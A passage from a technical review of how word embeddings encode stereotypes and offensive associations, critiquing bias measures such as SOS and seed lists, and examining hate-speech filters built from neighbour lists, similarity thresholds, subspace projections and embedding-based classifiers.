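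4. Within each category, assign every word to the name group with the closest average vector. Then pick the three words that lean most strongly towards each group, compared with the other groups and with the rest of the category.
5. Rotate all the name vectors together at random, 10,000 times, and repeat the selection. A rotation leaves the names in the same position relative to one another but scrambles their relation to the words. An association is significant if random rotations seldom produce one as strong, after a correction for the hundreds of associations tested.

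Swinger and colleagues then used paid workers in the United States to check the 12 strongest sets of associations in each embedding. The workers matched words to name groups according to society's stereotypes, not their own beliefs. Other workers rated how offensive the associations were.

| Embedding | Training text | Significant associations | Agreement with workers | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
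| word2vec | Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | web | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | web | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The workers chose from about eight name groups on average, so guessing would have produced agreement of roughly 12%. However, only the 37% of applicants who correctly placed more than half of a sample of names took part, and they earned a bonus for agreeing with one another. The test therefore favours stereotypes that many Americans know, and an association that is real but little known in the United States would count as a miss.

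Swinger and colleagues' method used only an embedding and a list of first names as input, yet its output included slurs for black, gay and transgender people and for people with mental disabilities. In fastText, the three worst-rated words for one name group were "dreads" and two slurs, which they masked. In word2vec, which was trained on news, a group of names whose bearers were 70% Hispanic was associated with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported". These associations are hostile but contain no obscenity, so a list of slurs would not catch them.

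Deleting the names would not solve the problem, because sports terms can also stand in for gender or race. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Swinger and colleagues found this kind of alignment in 97% to 99% of the combinations they checked. Some alignment was likely, because the algorithm had selected all of these words for their association with the same name groups.

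The method also misses groups without distinctive first names. No group of Asian-American names emerged, for instance, until the researchers used surnames instead. The algorithm selects words more strongly associated with one name group than with the others, so its output is not a list of nearest neighbours, and a slur on it may be far from every individual name. The method is still a good way to discover which associations to worry about.

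### Systematic offensive stereotyping

Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *SOS*, developed the only one of these scores designed specifically for offensive words. They define "systematic offensive stereotyping" as a systematic association in an embedding between profanity and marginalised groups. (Their "profanity" includes slurs.) They started with a list of 403 offensive expressions, dropped those of more than one word, and averaged the vectors of the remaining 279. The raw score of an identity term is the cosine similarity between its vector and this average, m. They then rescaled the scores within each embedding:

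SOS(w) = (cos(w, m) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

"Lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest raw scores among the identity terms in that embedding, so the term furthest from the average swear word gets 0 and the closest gets 1.

The marginalised groups are women (seven words, such as "wife" and "girl"), LGBTQ people (ten, including "queer") and non-white ethnicities (such as "arab" and "mexican"). The comparison groups are men, straight people and white ethnicities. The table below shows the average score for each group's words. The first column of scores combines the marginalised groups, and the second combines the comparison groups. The table omits three embeddings that are debiased versions of ones shown.

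| Embedding | Marginalised | Comparison | LGBTQ | Straight | Women | Men | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.418 | 0.340 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.456 | 0.390 |
| GloVe-Wikipedia | 0.464 | 0.260 | 0.669 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.234 | 0.169 |
| GloVe-Twitter | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.454 | no vectors | 0.679 | 0.447 | 0.464 | 0.398 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.466 | 0.319 | 0.582 | 0.361 | 0.509 | 0.436 | 0.282 | 0.244 |
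| Chan (4chan and 8chan) | 0.597 | 0.373 | 0.616 | 0.414 | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.326 | 0.176 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl, 42 billion tokens | 0.493 | 0.339 | 0.480 | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.462 | 0.446 | 0.291 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl, 840 billion tokens | 0.453 | 0.252 | 0.472 | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.192 | 0.548 | 0.278 |
| fastText, Common Crawl | 0.439 | 0.301 | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.494 | 0.311 |
| fastText, Common Crawl, with subword n-grams | 0.480 | 0.384 | 0.445 | 0.277 | 0.473 | 0.422 | 0.531 | 0.379 |
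| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 0.496 | 0.385 | 0.555 | 0.762 | 0.528 | 0.483 | 0.393 | 0.265 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news, with subword n-grams | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.579 |
| SSWE (Twitter, with sentiment information) | 0.569 | 0.537 | 0.438 | no vectors | 0.619 | 0.651 | 0.688 | 0.560 |

The paper's table of corpora gives the wrong source for two of these embeddings. It lists the 42-billion-token and 840-billion-token GloVe vectors as trained on Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword, a news collection. Those are the sources of the 6-billion-token GloVe-Wikipedia vectors. The two larger sets were trained on Common Crawl, as their names in the same paper indicate. The error doesn't affect the scores, but a reader who relied on the table would draw the wrong conclusions about encyclopedia and news text.

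The marginalised groups have a higher average than the comparison groups in 14 of the 15 embeddings. The exception is the fastText embedding trained on Wikipedia and news with subword n-grams, where they average 0.632 and the comparison groups 0.635. The embedding trained on the same text without subword n-grams gives 0.496 and 0.385. The gap is also smaller with subword n-grams in the Common Crawl pair, so shared letters may reduce the difference between groups, though two pairs of embeddings are limited evidence.

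A Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0001 for the overall difference. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the 15 embeddings are not independent. Three are edited copies of others, and several share a training text.

SSWE may be a second exception. GloVe-Twitter and SSWE have no vectors for either of the two words for straight people ("heterosexual" and "cisgender"), and Elsafoury and colleagues entered a zero for the group. Weighting the groups by their number of single words (7 for men, 12 for white ethnicities and 2 for straight people) reproduces the published comparison averages only if those zeros are included. Without them, the comparison average in SSWE rises from 0.537 to about 0.594, above the 0.569 for marginalised groups. In GloVe-Twitter, the average for marginalised groups is still well above the comparison average.

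In four of the ten embeddings in the table that have a score for straight people, they are closer to swear words than LGBTQ people are. The score probably reflects a shared topic in part, since "heterosexual" seems to occur mainly in texts about sex, as do many swear words, and writers are unlikely to insult people more often for being heterosexual than for being gay. Everyday language probably affects the scores too. In the Chan embedding, men score 0.699, more than LGBTQ people (0.616) and far more than non-white ethnicities (0.326), perhaps because people swear in the same sorts of sentences where they say "boy" or "husband". Nine of the white group's words are nationalities, such as "dutch" and "swedish", which tend to occur in quite different texts. The difference between women and men is better evidence of an offensive stereotype than the 0.880 for women alone, since the two lists consist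 of similar words.

*Thesis Distillation* describes a later version of the measure for three contextual models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. It compares the likelihood a model assigns to profane and pleasant versions of a sentence about a group. All three models showed the association, but it was not always stronger for marginalised groups.

### Comparing one embedding with another

The rescaling mostly makes embeddings harder to compare, although it was meant to make this easier. Suppose the raw similarities of the identity terms range from 0.05 to 0.15 in one embedding and from 0.20 to 0.60 in another. A group with an average of 0.12 in the first gets a score of 0.70, while a group with an average of 0.38 in the second gets 0.45. The first embedding looks worse even though its identity terms are much further from swear words. This happens because the score only measures where a group falls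 between the lowest and highest identity terms of its own embedding. Comparing two groups within one embedding is safer, because rescaling does not change their order.

GloVe-Wikipedia has the highest LGBTQ score of all 15 embeddings, 0.669, which Elsafoury and colleagues call notable because Wikipedia should contain little profanity. They conclude from a Friedman test (p = 0.048) that it is significantly more biased against LGBTQ people than the others. But that test indicates only that the embeddings are not all alike, and doesn't show which ones differ. The score means that, within the Wikipedia embedding, LGBTQ words are nearer to swear words than most other identity terms are. They could still be further from swear words than the same terms are in the Twitter embedding, which scores 0.454. The raw cosine similarities would show whether they are.

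### The average swear word and the nearest neighbours

The neighbour lists for "queer" show the opposite pattern to those two scores. None of the word's five nearest neighbours in GloVe-Wikipedia are insults, but three of the five in GloVe-Twitter are. One word cannot outweigh an average over ten. The two methods also measure different things, so they could disagree even without the rescaling.

A term's average similarity to a list of offensive words does not determine whether any of them are among its nearest neighbours. Suppose an identity term has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one slur on a list of 279 offensive words and 0 with the rest. The slur is probably among the term's nearest neighbours, yet the average similarity is only 0.8/279, or about 0.003. Another term might have a similarity of 0.3 with every word on the list. Its average is about a hundred times higher, but if it has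 ten harmless neighbours with similarities above 0.5, none of the listed words is among its ten nearest neighbours.

The score therefore does not establish whether a slur is among a word's ten nearest neighbours. For a word list built from nearest neighbours, a more useful measure would be the number of offensive words among the ten nearest neighbours of each identity term and of ordinary words of similar frequency. An average may be more relevant to a classifier that uses the whole vector, although Elsafoury and colleagues found no evidence that their scores explain how well such classifiers detect hate speech.

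### The check against surveys of online hate

To test whether the scores reflect something real, Elsafoury and colleagues compared them with a survey of people aged 15 to 30 in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They took the figures from Hawdon, Oksanen and Räsänen (2015), in *Online Extremism and Online Hate*. The US figures are 61% for LGBTQ people, 60% for ethnicity and 44% for women. For each embedding, they calculated the correlation between these three percentages and the three group scores.

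The paper describes the percentages as the share of each group that experienced online hate. But the survey asked young people whether they had seen hateful material in the past three months, and asked those who had what it was about. So 61% is the share of young Americans exposed to such material who had seen hate about sexual orientation, whatever their own orientation. The figure for women is for hate about gender, which can include hate against men. The percentages are useful for describing what circulates online, but they are not rates of victimisation.

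A bigger problem is that each correlation is based on only three points, so it has to exceed 0.997 to reach the usual level of statistical significance. The American percentages for LGBTQ people and ethnicity are also nearly identical, so the result depends mostly on whether women score lower or higher than the other two groups. The correlations calculated from the published scores are above 0.99 for word2vec, about 0.10 for GloVe-Wikipedia and about −0.82 for the Chan embedding.

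In their slides, *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping Bias in Word Embeddings*, Elsafoury and colleagues expected the embeddings most biased against women to correlate negatively with the survey, and those most biased against the other two groups to correlate positively. But they used their own scores to decide which embeddings are most biased against women. If women score highest in an embedding, its correlation with the American figures has to be negative, whatever text it was trained on. Because the pattern follows from arithmetic, it cannot confirm the measure. WEAT and two other scores correlated positively with the survey in all the embeddings. This would normally count in their favour, but Elsafoury and colleagues counted it against them because those scores did not vary in the expected way.

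### The choice of seed words

All of these scores except Swinger and colleagues' need seed lists of groups or attributes. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers and found that many had obvious flaws. A list of "unpleasant" words included "cancer", "jail" and "poverty", which may be more common in texts about some groups for reasons other than prejudice. A list for domestic work contained "mom", so using it to test whether women are associated with housework would partly compare women with women. Two paired lists, one of black surnames and one of white surnames, both contained "harris" and "robinson". Seven of the 18 papers had taken seeds from earlier bias research, often with little further checking.

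Antoniak and Mimno also showed that the choice of word list can change the result. They trained embeddings on reader reviews of romance novels and of history and biography books, then used several published lists of female words to measure how close words for women were to a set of unpleasant words. The results for romance were similar with every list, but those for history and biography varied widely. A scholar comparing the two genres could therefore find a clear difference or none, depending on the list. Results also varied between lists in the large Google News embedding, so the variation is not due only to small amounts of training text.

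van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the experiments from scratch because the original code was not public, and reproduced most of the results. They also found that published lists of female words differed greatly in their similarity to unpleasantness. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that a bias is harder to isolate when the two seed lists resemble each other, and that other texts showed similar trends. In the replication, this held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

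Elsafoury and colleagues addressed some of this criticism by using words such as "gay" and "mexican" instead of personal names. However, their choice of swear words could also skew the results. Slurs tend to lie near the names of the groups they target, so a list with a dozen slurs for gay people and none for Swedes would move the average swear word towards "gay" simply because of which words were included. When they repeated the measurement with a different list of 427 swear words, marginalised groups scored significantly higher in 11 out of 15 embeddings.

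## Filters built from neighbour lists and similarity thresholds

A slur among the neighbours of "gay" is a nuisance in a search engine, but it helps someone compiling a list of slurs. People invent insults and disguise old ones faster than anyone can list them by hand. A new insult tends to occur in the same contexts as older ones, so its vector should lie near theirs. Several kinds of filter use this proximity, and all of them have to deal with the harmless words nearby.

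### Expanding a word list

List expansion usually has five steps:

1. Collect a seed list of known offensive words.
2. Look up the nearest neighbours of each seed, preferably in an embedding trained on the kind of text that the filter will see.
3. Keep the neighbours whose cosine similarity to a seed is above a threshold, or keep a fixed number for each seed.
4. Ask people to read the candidates and strike out the harmless ones.
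5. Add the remaining words to the seeds.

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, followed all five steps. They pooled six published lists, the longest of which had 11,008 entries, and cut them down to 749 seeds. Much of the cutting removed words that are nearly always harmless, such as "India", which Hatebase, a public database of hateful terms, lists as a slur. As a seed, "India" would have brought in the names of other countries, because its vector reflects its ordinary use. They tried similarity thresholds of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 and chose 0.75. They then checked every candidate by hand and threw out 36%. The finished lists had 1,006 words with word2vec, 1,010 with GloVe and 1,433 with BERT.

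Ali and colleagues gave each list to a trained classifier and tested it on labelled tweets. Its accuracy rose from 79% with the seeds alone to 82% with the word2vec list, 83% with GloVe and 85% with BERT. But recall, the share of hateful tweets that it found, fell from 74% to 70% with word2vec and 68% with GloVe, though it rose to 93% with BERT. Adding words to a list cannot lower the recall of a filter that simply looks for listed words. The classifier evidently learned to use the lists differently, so the experiment does not show how well they would work on their own.

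The results of human review also depend on the reviewers' judgment. The new vocabulary included "sigma" and "karen", and Ali and colleagues' system flagged the post "typical sigma behavior", which a commercial service had let through. They count this as a success, but many readers would call it a false positive.

The third step has two standard versions, which Schindler, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *LGDE*, write out formally. With a threshold ε, the expanded list is

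W(ε) = all words v for which cos(w, v) ≥ ε for at least one seed w

The other version takes the k nearest neighbours of every seed, regardless of how similar they are. If a seed has only three close relatives and k is 20, the list gains 17 words that may have little to do with the seed. A threshold avoids this, but vectors are more crowded in some regions than in others, so a value that suits one seed may be too strict or too loose for another.

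Both versions also miss indirect links. A seed may be close to one variant spelling, which is close to a second variant whose similarity to the seed falls just short of the threshold. Schindler and colleagues connect words into a network, adjusting for how crowded each region is. They then look for the group of words in which a random walk from the seed tends to stay. On posts from Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, this method found words typical of hate speech more reliably than direct similarity did. Links like these could presumably also lead from a slur to a milder nickname, and from there to the ordinary name of the group.

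Projects differ mainly in how many words they add and how carefully they check them. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020), a word list for studying threatening language, expanded 1,951 seeds to 24,322 words by adding ten GloVe neighbours for each seed, plus related words from WordNet. *Monitoring Targeted Hate in Online Environments* (2018) added 15 neighbours for each term, using vectors trained on websites critical of immigration. In *Hate begets Hate*, Mathew et al. (2019) trained vectors on Gab posts to find local slang and spelling variants, then selected the hateful words by hand.

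Even the published lists that supply the seeds need cleaning. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, pooled nine lists and got 21,263 entries, many of them noise. Of the 6,696 words left after basic cleaning, at least 2,503 had both an offensive and a harmless sense in Wiktionary. Such a seed is likely to bring in neighbours of both senses, so "cracker" could add words for biscuits to a list of slurs. These errors can affect more than comment moderation if someone reuses the list to filter training text for language models.

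### Abusive words and merely negative ones

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, compared expansion by word vectors with a method that also uses other evidence. The program had to pick out the abusive words from a set of only negative words. To train it, they took 1,500 negative words from an existing list, added 150 common insults and showed each word to five raters. A word counted as abusive only if at least four raters agreed, and 551 of the 1,650 words met that standard.

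Each method received an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of the words a method labels abusive that are in fact abusive. Spreading labels from seeds through a network of similar vectors, the method closest to a plain neighbour search, scored 74.0. A classifier using only the vectors scored 75.7, one using only linguistic evidence scored 77.5, and a combination of all three scored 81.6.

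The linguistic evidence included dictionary definitions and the words people use to complete phrases such as "called me a ___". The ten most common of these words were all insults on Twitter, but in a general web corpus they included "name", "hero" and "saint".

Wiegand and colleagues then ran the combined method on the negative words in Wiktionary, which produced a list of 2,989 abusive words. For comparison, they made a list of the same length with SentProp, a program that uses only seeds and vectors. To test the lists, they trained a classifier on one collection of labelled comments and tested it on another, for all 12 pairings of four collections. The F1 scores below are averages over the 12 results.

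| List | Words | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No list (always guess the more common label) | – | 43.5 |
| Hatebase | 430 | 45.0 |
| Wiktionary's derogatory terms | 1,609 | 48.0 |
| Ottawa, an older hand-made list | 1,746 | 53.6 |
| Words that the raters judged abusive | 551 | 58.0 |
| Expansion with vectors only | 2,989 | 62.7 |
| Expansion with vectors and linguistic evidence | 2,989 | 67.4 |

Vectors alone therefore gave a useful expansion, although on Wikipedia comments it did slightly worse than the 551 words the raters had chosen (63.5 against 66.2). The gain from the larger lists may partly reflect a difference in input, because the classifier received a simple count of words from the raters' list but a ranking by confidence for the list in the last row. The older lists did poorly because Hatebase contains "pancake" and "Pepsi", and the other two contain ambiguous words such as "bag",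 "Tim" and "yellow".

Starting from negative words should also keep most identity terms off the list, since "Mexican" and "lesbian" are not negative. This protection is incomplete because Wiegand and colleagues used word vectors to decide which Wiktionary entries were negative, and Sweeney and Najafian found that a classifier of that kind rates some nationalities as much more negative than others.

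### Scoring a whole message

A filter can apply a similarity threshold to incoming text without an expanded list, which amounts to scoring each message by the highest similarity between any of its words and any offensive seed. Averaging over the words instead can rank a harmless message above an offensive one. For example, a ten-word message with one slur from the seed list (similarity 1.0) and nine words at 0.1 averages 0.19, while a ten-word message about gay rights with three identity terms at 0.6 and seven words at 0.1 averages 0.25. The highest similarity ranks them correctly, at 1.0 and 0.6, but it tends to rise with message length because each extra word is another chance to exceed the threshold.

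Ògúnrẹ̀mí, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Bias in Pre-Trained Word Embeddings for Unsupervised Microaggression Detection*, used identity terms as seeds instead of offensive words. Microaggressions are everyday slights, often without a single rude word, so a list of insults would miss most of them. The filter uses the biased associations in the vectors to find them:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of each word in the message to each seed. For race, the seeds are "white", "black", "asian", "latino", "hispanic", "arab", "african" and "caucasian".
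2. Discard the similarities below a threshold.
3. Compute the variance of the remaining ones, and flag the message if any word's variance is above a second threshold.

In "Ford: Built With Tools, Not With Chopsticks", the word "chopsticks" has a similarity of 0.237 to "asian", much higher than to the other seeds. The variance step excludes words such as "people", which are similar to all the seeds and so don't indicate any one group. But it also excludes any word that is similar enough to only one seed, however strong the link, because the variance of a single number is zero.

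The test set consisted of random posts from Tumblr, a blogging site, and microaggressions that people had quoted there. The researchers tuned both thresholds separately for each embedding.

| Embedding | Gender: microaggressions caught | Gender: other posts flagged | Race: microaggressions caught | Race: other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 57% | 25% | 55% | 13% |
| GloVe | 85% | 62% | 90% | 63% |
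| word2vec | 63% | 21% | 58% | 19% |

GloVe caught the most, but only by flagging more than 60% of the other posts. The fastText and word2vec results are respectable for a method that needs labelled examples only to tune the thresholds. But a random post may not mention race or gender, so a filter could do well on this test just by recognising the topic.

Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues chose stricter thresholds, which gave a precision of over 90% on the Tumblr data, and ran the filter on tweets that contained words related to race or gender. It flagged 13,004 of 373,631 tweets for race and 6,306 of 256,843 for gender. They found real microaggressions among the flagged tweets, but also many tweets that merely discussed race or gender, and some that mentioned the White House. The stricter similarity threshold for race was 0.12, far below the 0.75 that Ali and colleagues used, so a threshold chosen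 for one filter is of little use in another.

### Subtracting the group from the slur

A word can be similar to a slur because it refers to the same group or because it expresses contempt for that group, and subtracting vectors can separate the two. If the first number in a vector stands for the group and the second for contempt, an identity term might be (4, 0) and a slur (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would flag both. Subtracting the identity term from the slur gives (0, 3), a direction that represents only contempt. The slur has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with this direction, and the identity term has a cosine similarity of 0.

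Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2023), in *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech via Light-Weight Dimension Projection*, paired 15 slurs with neutral names for the same groups and averaged the 15 differences between their vectors. A term counts as hateful if its cosine similarity to this average is positive, and neutral if it is negative. The vectors came from DistilBERT, a small model that gives a word different vectors in different contexts. For the 15 pairs, the researchers averaged each term's vectors over ten Reddit comments to get one fixed vector per term, much like a static embedding.

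On 70 other terms from the same source, the method found 33 of 40 slurs and did not flag any of the 30 neutral terms. This is encouraging because the neutral terms were names of groups that slurs target, which a similarity threshold risks flagging by mistake. The method did less well on 100 nouns for people, taken from the HateXplain posts, finding 86% of the hateful ones but also flagging 34% of the neutral ones.

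On nouns of all kinds, the method was 55% accurate, worse than the 62% it would have achieved by calling everything neutral. It flagged 1,992 of 4,554 neutral uses, including "tweets" and "propaganda", and missed 1,337 of 2,824 hateful ones. Some of these errors are faults in the labels, though. The HateXplain annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful, and these often included "feminist", "homosexuals" and "refugee". The method rated such words as neutral, as a filter should, but this counted as a mistake in the test.

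In *Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces*, Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) used a fastText embedding trained on 50 million German tweets, so their word-level results apply directly to static embeddings. They paired 100 German insults with neutral nouns such as "Mann" (man) and "Frau" (woman). They looked for several directions, which together form a subspace, rather than one, and trained a simple classifier on each word's position in that subspace. With 90 pairs, the classifier achieved an F1 of 96 on new nouns for people, 90 on other nouns, and 100 on verbs and adjectives. Each test list had only 50 words, half of them profane, so misclassifying one word changes the F1 by about two points.

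They also removed the subspace from the vectors of five insults and looked up the nearest neighbours again. Before the removal, the four nearest neighbours were mostly spelling variants and compounds of the insult. Afterwards, the four nearest neighbours of the German loan of the English b-word were "Frau", "Afrikanerin" (African woman), "Mann" and "Amerikanerin" (American woman). Removing the contempt from a slur leaves roughly the group it targets, though "Afrikanerin" suggests that an ethnic association also remained.

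Hahn and colleagues had less success with whole sentences, for which they used BERT. The best F1 for recognising German hate speech was 63.5. Most errors in the four languages they tested were neutral tweets that the system flagged, often because of words about religion, race or politics.

### Ordinary words as coded slurs

Around 2016, some extremist users began replacing slurs with harmless words, such as the names of technology companies, to get past automatic filters. No list of insults would include these words, but their nearest neighbours in an embedding can reveal that they are being used as slurs.

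Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, trained one set of vectors on articles and tweets from an extremist network and another on ordinary tweets. In the ordinary tweets, the nearest neighbours of one messaging service's name were similar services and related words. In the extremist text, they included words for ethnic groups and vermin. The difference was clearest when the vectors were trained on grammatical relations, such as which verbs take the word as their object. With the usual method of training on nearby words, the name still had mostly technical neighbours in the extremist text.

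A strong candidate had to have at least one known hate word among its five nearest neighbours and be more common in the extremist text than in ordinary tweets. The search returned 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones, which Taylor and colleagues treat as suggestions for people to check.

Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, used distance rather than similarity to find code words. They took 850 hateful tweets that contained one known code word and looked up the other nouns in vectors trained on news. In news text, a company's name has little to do with the other words in a hateful tweet, so code words are far from the words around them. The method narrowed the nouns to ten, six of which were code words or parts of one. The other four included "blind" and "youtube". Three code words were missing because the news embedding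 had no vectors for them.

A slur among the nearest neighbours of a company's name accurately reflects how members of the extremist network use that name, but on a general website, a filter that had learned the same association would flag people arranging a video call.

This problem is milder with conventional insults. Dinu and colleagues checked how many tweets in published hate speech datasets contained a word from their list of derogatory terms. In one dataset, 78% of the hateful tweets contained one, but so did 53% of those labelled neither hateful nor offensive. In another, only 8 of 1,970 racist tweets contained a listed word.

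### Choosing a threshold

An invented example shows how raising the threshold affects identity terms. Looking up 20 neighbours for each of 100 seeds gives 2,000 results. Suppose that removing repeats and seeds leaves 1,000 new words, of which 400 are offensive, 60 are identity terms and 540 are other harmless words.

| Threshold | New words | Offensive | Identity terms | Other harmless words | Precision | Identity terms as a share of errors |
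|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 400 | 60 | 540 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 360 | 50 | 190 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 300 | 40 | 60 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 170 | 20 | 10 | 85% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 4 | 1 | 90% | 80% |

The size of the example is realistic, since *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) describes automatically expanding a list of 100 hateful German words to 2,000, with an F1 of 75%. The precision is also plausible, since Ali and colleagues kept 64% of their candidates, though they do not report how many of the discarded words were identity terms. The main assumption is that identity terms are closer to slurs than other harmless words are. This follows from the contexts they share with slurs, but the effect may be weaker in fastText, where spelling variants can fill the first few places in the neighbour list, as they did for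 Hahn and colleagues.

A higher threshold removes unrelated words first, so identity terms make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Because identity terms are common, they also cause more wrong flags than their number suggests. Suppose each offensive word occurs in 10 of every million messages, each identity term in 500 and each other harmless word in 100, and that no message contains two of them. At a threshold of 0.7, in every million messages, the new words would flag 1,700 offensive messages, 10,000 messages with identity terms and 1,000 others. Only about 13% of the flagged messages would be offensive, even though 85% of the new words are offensive.

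Removing the 20 identity terms by hand would raise this to 63% and take a reviewer a few minutes, but the reviewer would have to recognise them, which is harder with the name of a small ethnic group or a reclaimed slur. A filter that computes similarities as messages arrive has no list to review, and neither does a trained classifier that receives the vectors directly. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would leave four identity terms on the list but lose 355 of the 400 offensive words. A new slur and the name of the group it targets are both close to the old slurs, for much the same reason, so a threshold on similarity alone cannot reliably keep the slur and exclude the group's name.

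## Classifiers built on pretrained word vectors

A classifier built on a static embedding can score words that never appeared in a labelled comment. The arithmetic of a simple classifier shows how an identity term can get a high score because its vector is close to those of slurs. It is much less certain how often this causes wrong moderation decisions.

### How a word gets a score without a label

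The simplest classifier of this kind represents a comment by the average of its word vectors. It multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = θ · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n + b

Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the comment's n words, θ is the list of weights and b is the constant. Multiplying out the bracket gives

score = (θ · v₁ + θ · v₂ + … + θ · vₙ)/n + b

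Each word therefore adds a fixed amount, θ · v, divided by the length of the comment, regardless of which other words the comment contains.

Training usually starts with all the weights at zero. When the classifier scores an abusive comment too low, the program adds a small multiple of that comment's average vector to the weights. When it scores a harmless comment too high, the program subtracts one. The final weights are a sum of the training comments' vectors, so the score of any word u is

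θ · u = α₁(x₁ · u) + α₂(x₂ · u) + … + αₘ(xₘ · u)

where x₁ to xₘ are the average vectors of the m training comments, and each α is positive for an abusive comment and negative for a harmless one. Nothing in this formula requires u to occur in any of the comments. The word scores high if its vector has larger dot products with the abusive comments than with the harmless ones.

The introduction used three invented vectors: (1, 2, 2) for an identity term, (2, 3, 6) for a slur and (6, 2, −3) for "teapot". Suppose a classifier is trained on only two comments, an abusive one consisting of the slur and a harmless one consisting of "teapot". The weights (−4, 1, 9)/49 give the slur a score of 1 and "teapot" a score of −1. The identity term then scores (−4 + 2 + 18)/49, or about 0.33. With a cut-off of zero, the classifier flags the identity term, although it appears in neither training comment.

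Adding one comment to the training data, the identity term labelled "harmless", can undo this. The weights (5/7, −11/7, 5/7) then fit all three comments perfectly, giving 1 for the slur and −1 for each of the other two words. So a classifier can score two words differently even when their cosine similarity is 0.95. But the new θ is about nine times as long as the old one, and many training programs penalise large weights to avoid overfitting. In practice it may take many harmless examples to separate a word from a close neighbour.

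Inherited scores should therefore matter most for words that are rare in the labelled comments, such as the names of small ethnic groups. They should also matter more in short comments, where each word contributes more to the average. More complex classifiers, such as neural networks that process words in order, also have to rely on the vector when a word has no labelled examples, even though they do not simply add up a fixed amount for each word.

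Some classifiers adjust the word vectors during training instead of keeping them fixed. This only partly solves the problem, because a word that never occurs in the labelled comments keeps its original vector and neighbours.

### Italian food and Mexican food

Robyn Speer built a classifier of this kind in 2017 for ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial that deliberately takes the easiest option at every step. The classifier used the GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. Speer trained it on 90% of a published list of positive and negative words, and it correctly labelled 95% of the remaining words. It also classified the misspelling "disapointment" as strongly negative.

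A word's score is the logarithm of the odds that the word is positive, so zero separates positive words from negative ones. Speer scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. With a linear classifier, this gives the same result as scoring the average of the word vectors.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 2.04 |
| "Let's go get Chinese food" | 1.41 |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 0.39 |
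| "My name is Emily" | 2.23 |
| "My name is Heather" | 1.40 |
| "My name is Yvette" | 0.98 |
| "My name is Shaniqua" | −0.47 |

Averaging makes the differences between words look smaller than they are. The program splits the first sentence into six pieces (it counts the "s" in "let's" as a word), so a difference of 1.65 between the Italian and Mexican sentences means the scores of the two adjectives differ by about 9.9. That is roughly the difference between "world-famous", at 6.9, and "undecided", at −2.8.

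Speer then scored 153 first names from four lists of typically white, black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim names. "Hank" scored 0.39, for example, and "Alya" scored 3.92. Speer compared the lists using the F statistic, which measures the variation between groups relative to the variation within them and is usually around 1 if the groups do not differ. Here it was 13.0, a result that would occur by chance about once in 8 million tries. Scores also varied a great deal within each list, and the list a name came from explained only 21% of the variation.

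With word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the classifier was almost as accurate (94.3%) and F was 15.6. Speer concluded that word2vec was even worse than GloVe, but the two values are too close to rank the embeddings with any confidence. They do suggest that edited news is no protection. (A version of the classifier that used ConceptNet's own debiased vectors had a much lower F.)

The training list contained no neutral words, which might have forced the classifier to rate "Mexican" as either positive or negative. Speer added 800 neutral words and weighted them strongly, but the results hardly changed.

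These results concern sentiment, not moderation. Words with strongly negative scores included "fidget" and "interrupt", which no moderator would remove. A low score for Mexican food does not get a comment deleted, but it could distort a ranking of restaurants. Speer had noticed in an earlier experiment that Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

The tutorial is still good evidence that a classifier can acquire a bias about a group from the word vectors alone. The tutorial's classifier was trained on single words, so it cannot have learned the bias from hostile sentences about Mexicans or people called Shaniqua. But it also saw no harmless sentences about them that could have corrected the bias. A moderation classifier learns from thousands of whole comments, many of which mention these groups.

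### The same effect in German

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in word embeddings*, found a similar pattern in GloVe vectors they trained on the German Wikipedia and on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main political parties. Words for foreigners were close to words about immigration and crime, and words for homosexuality were close to negative words. The Wikipedia vectors contained stronger stereotypes, such as those about occupations, while the social media vectors contained more outright prejudice.

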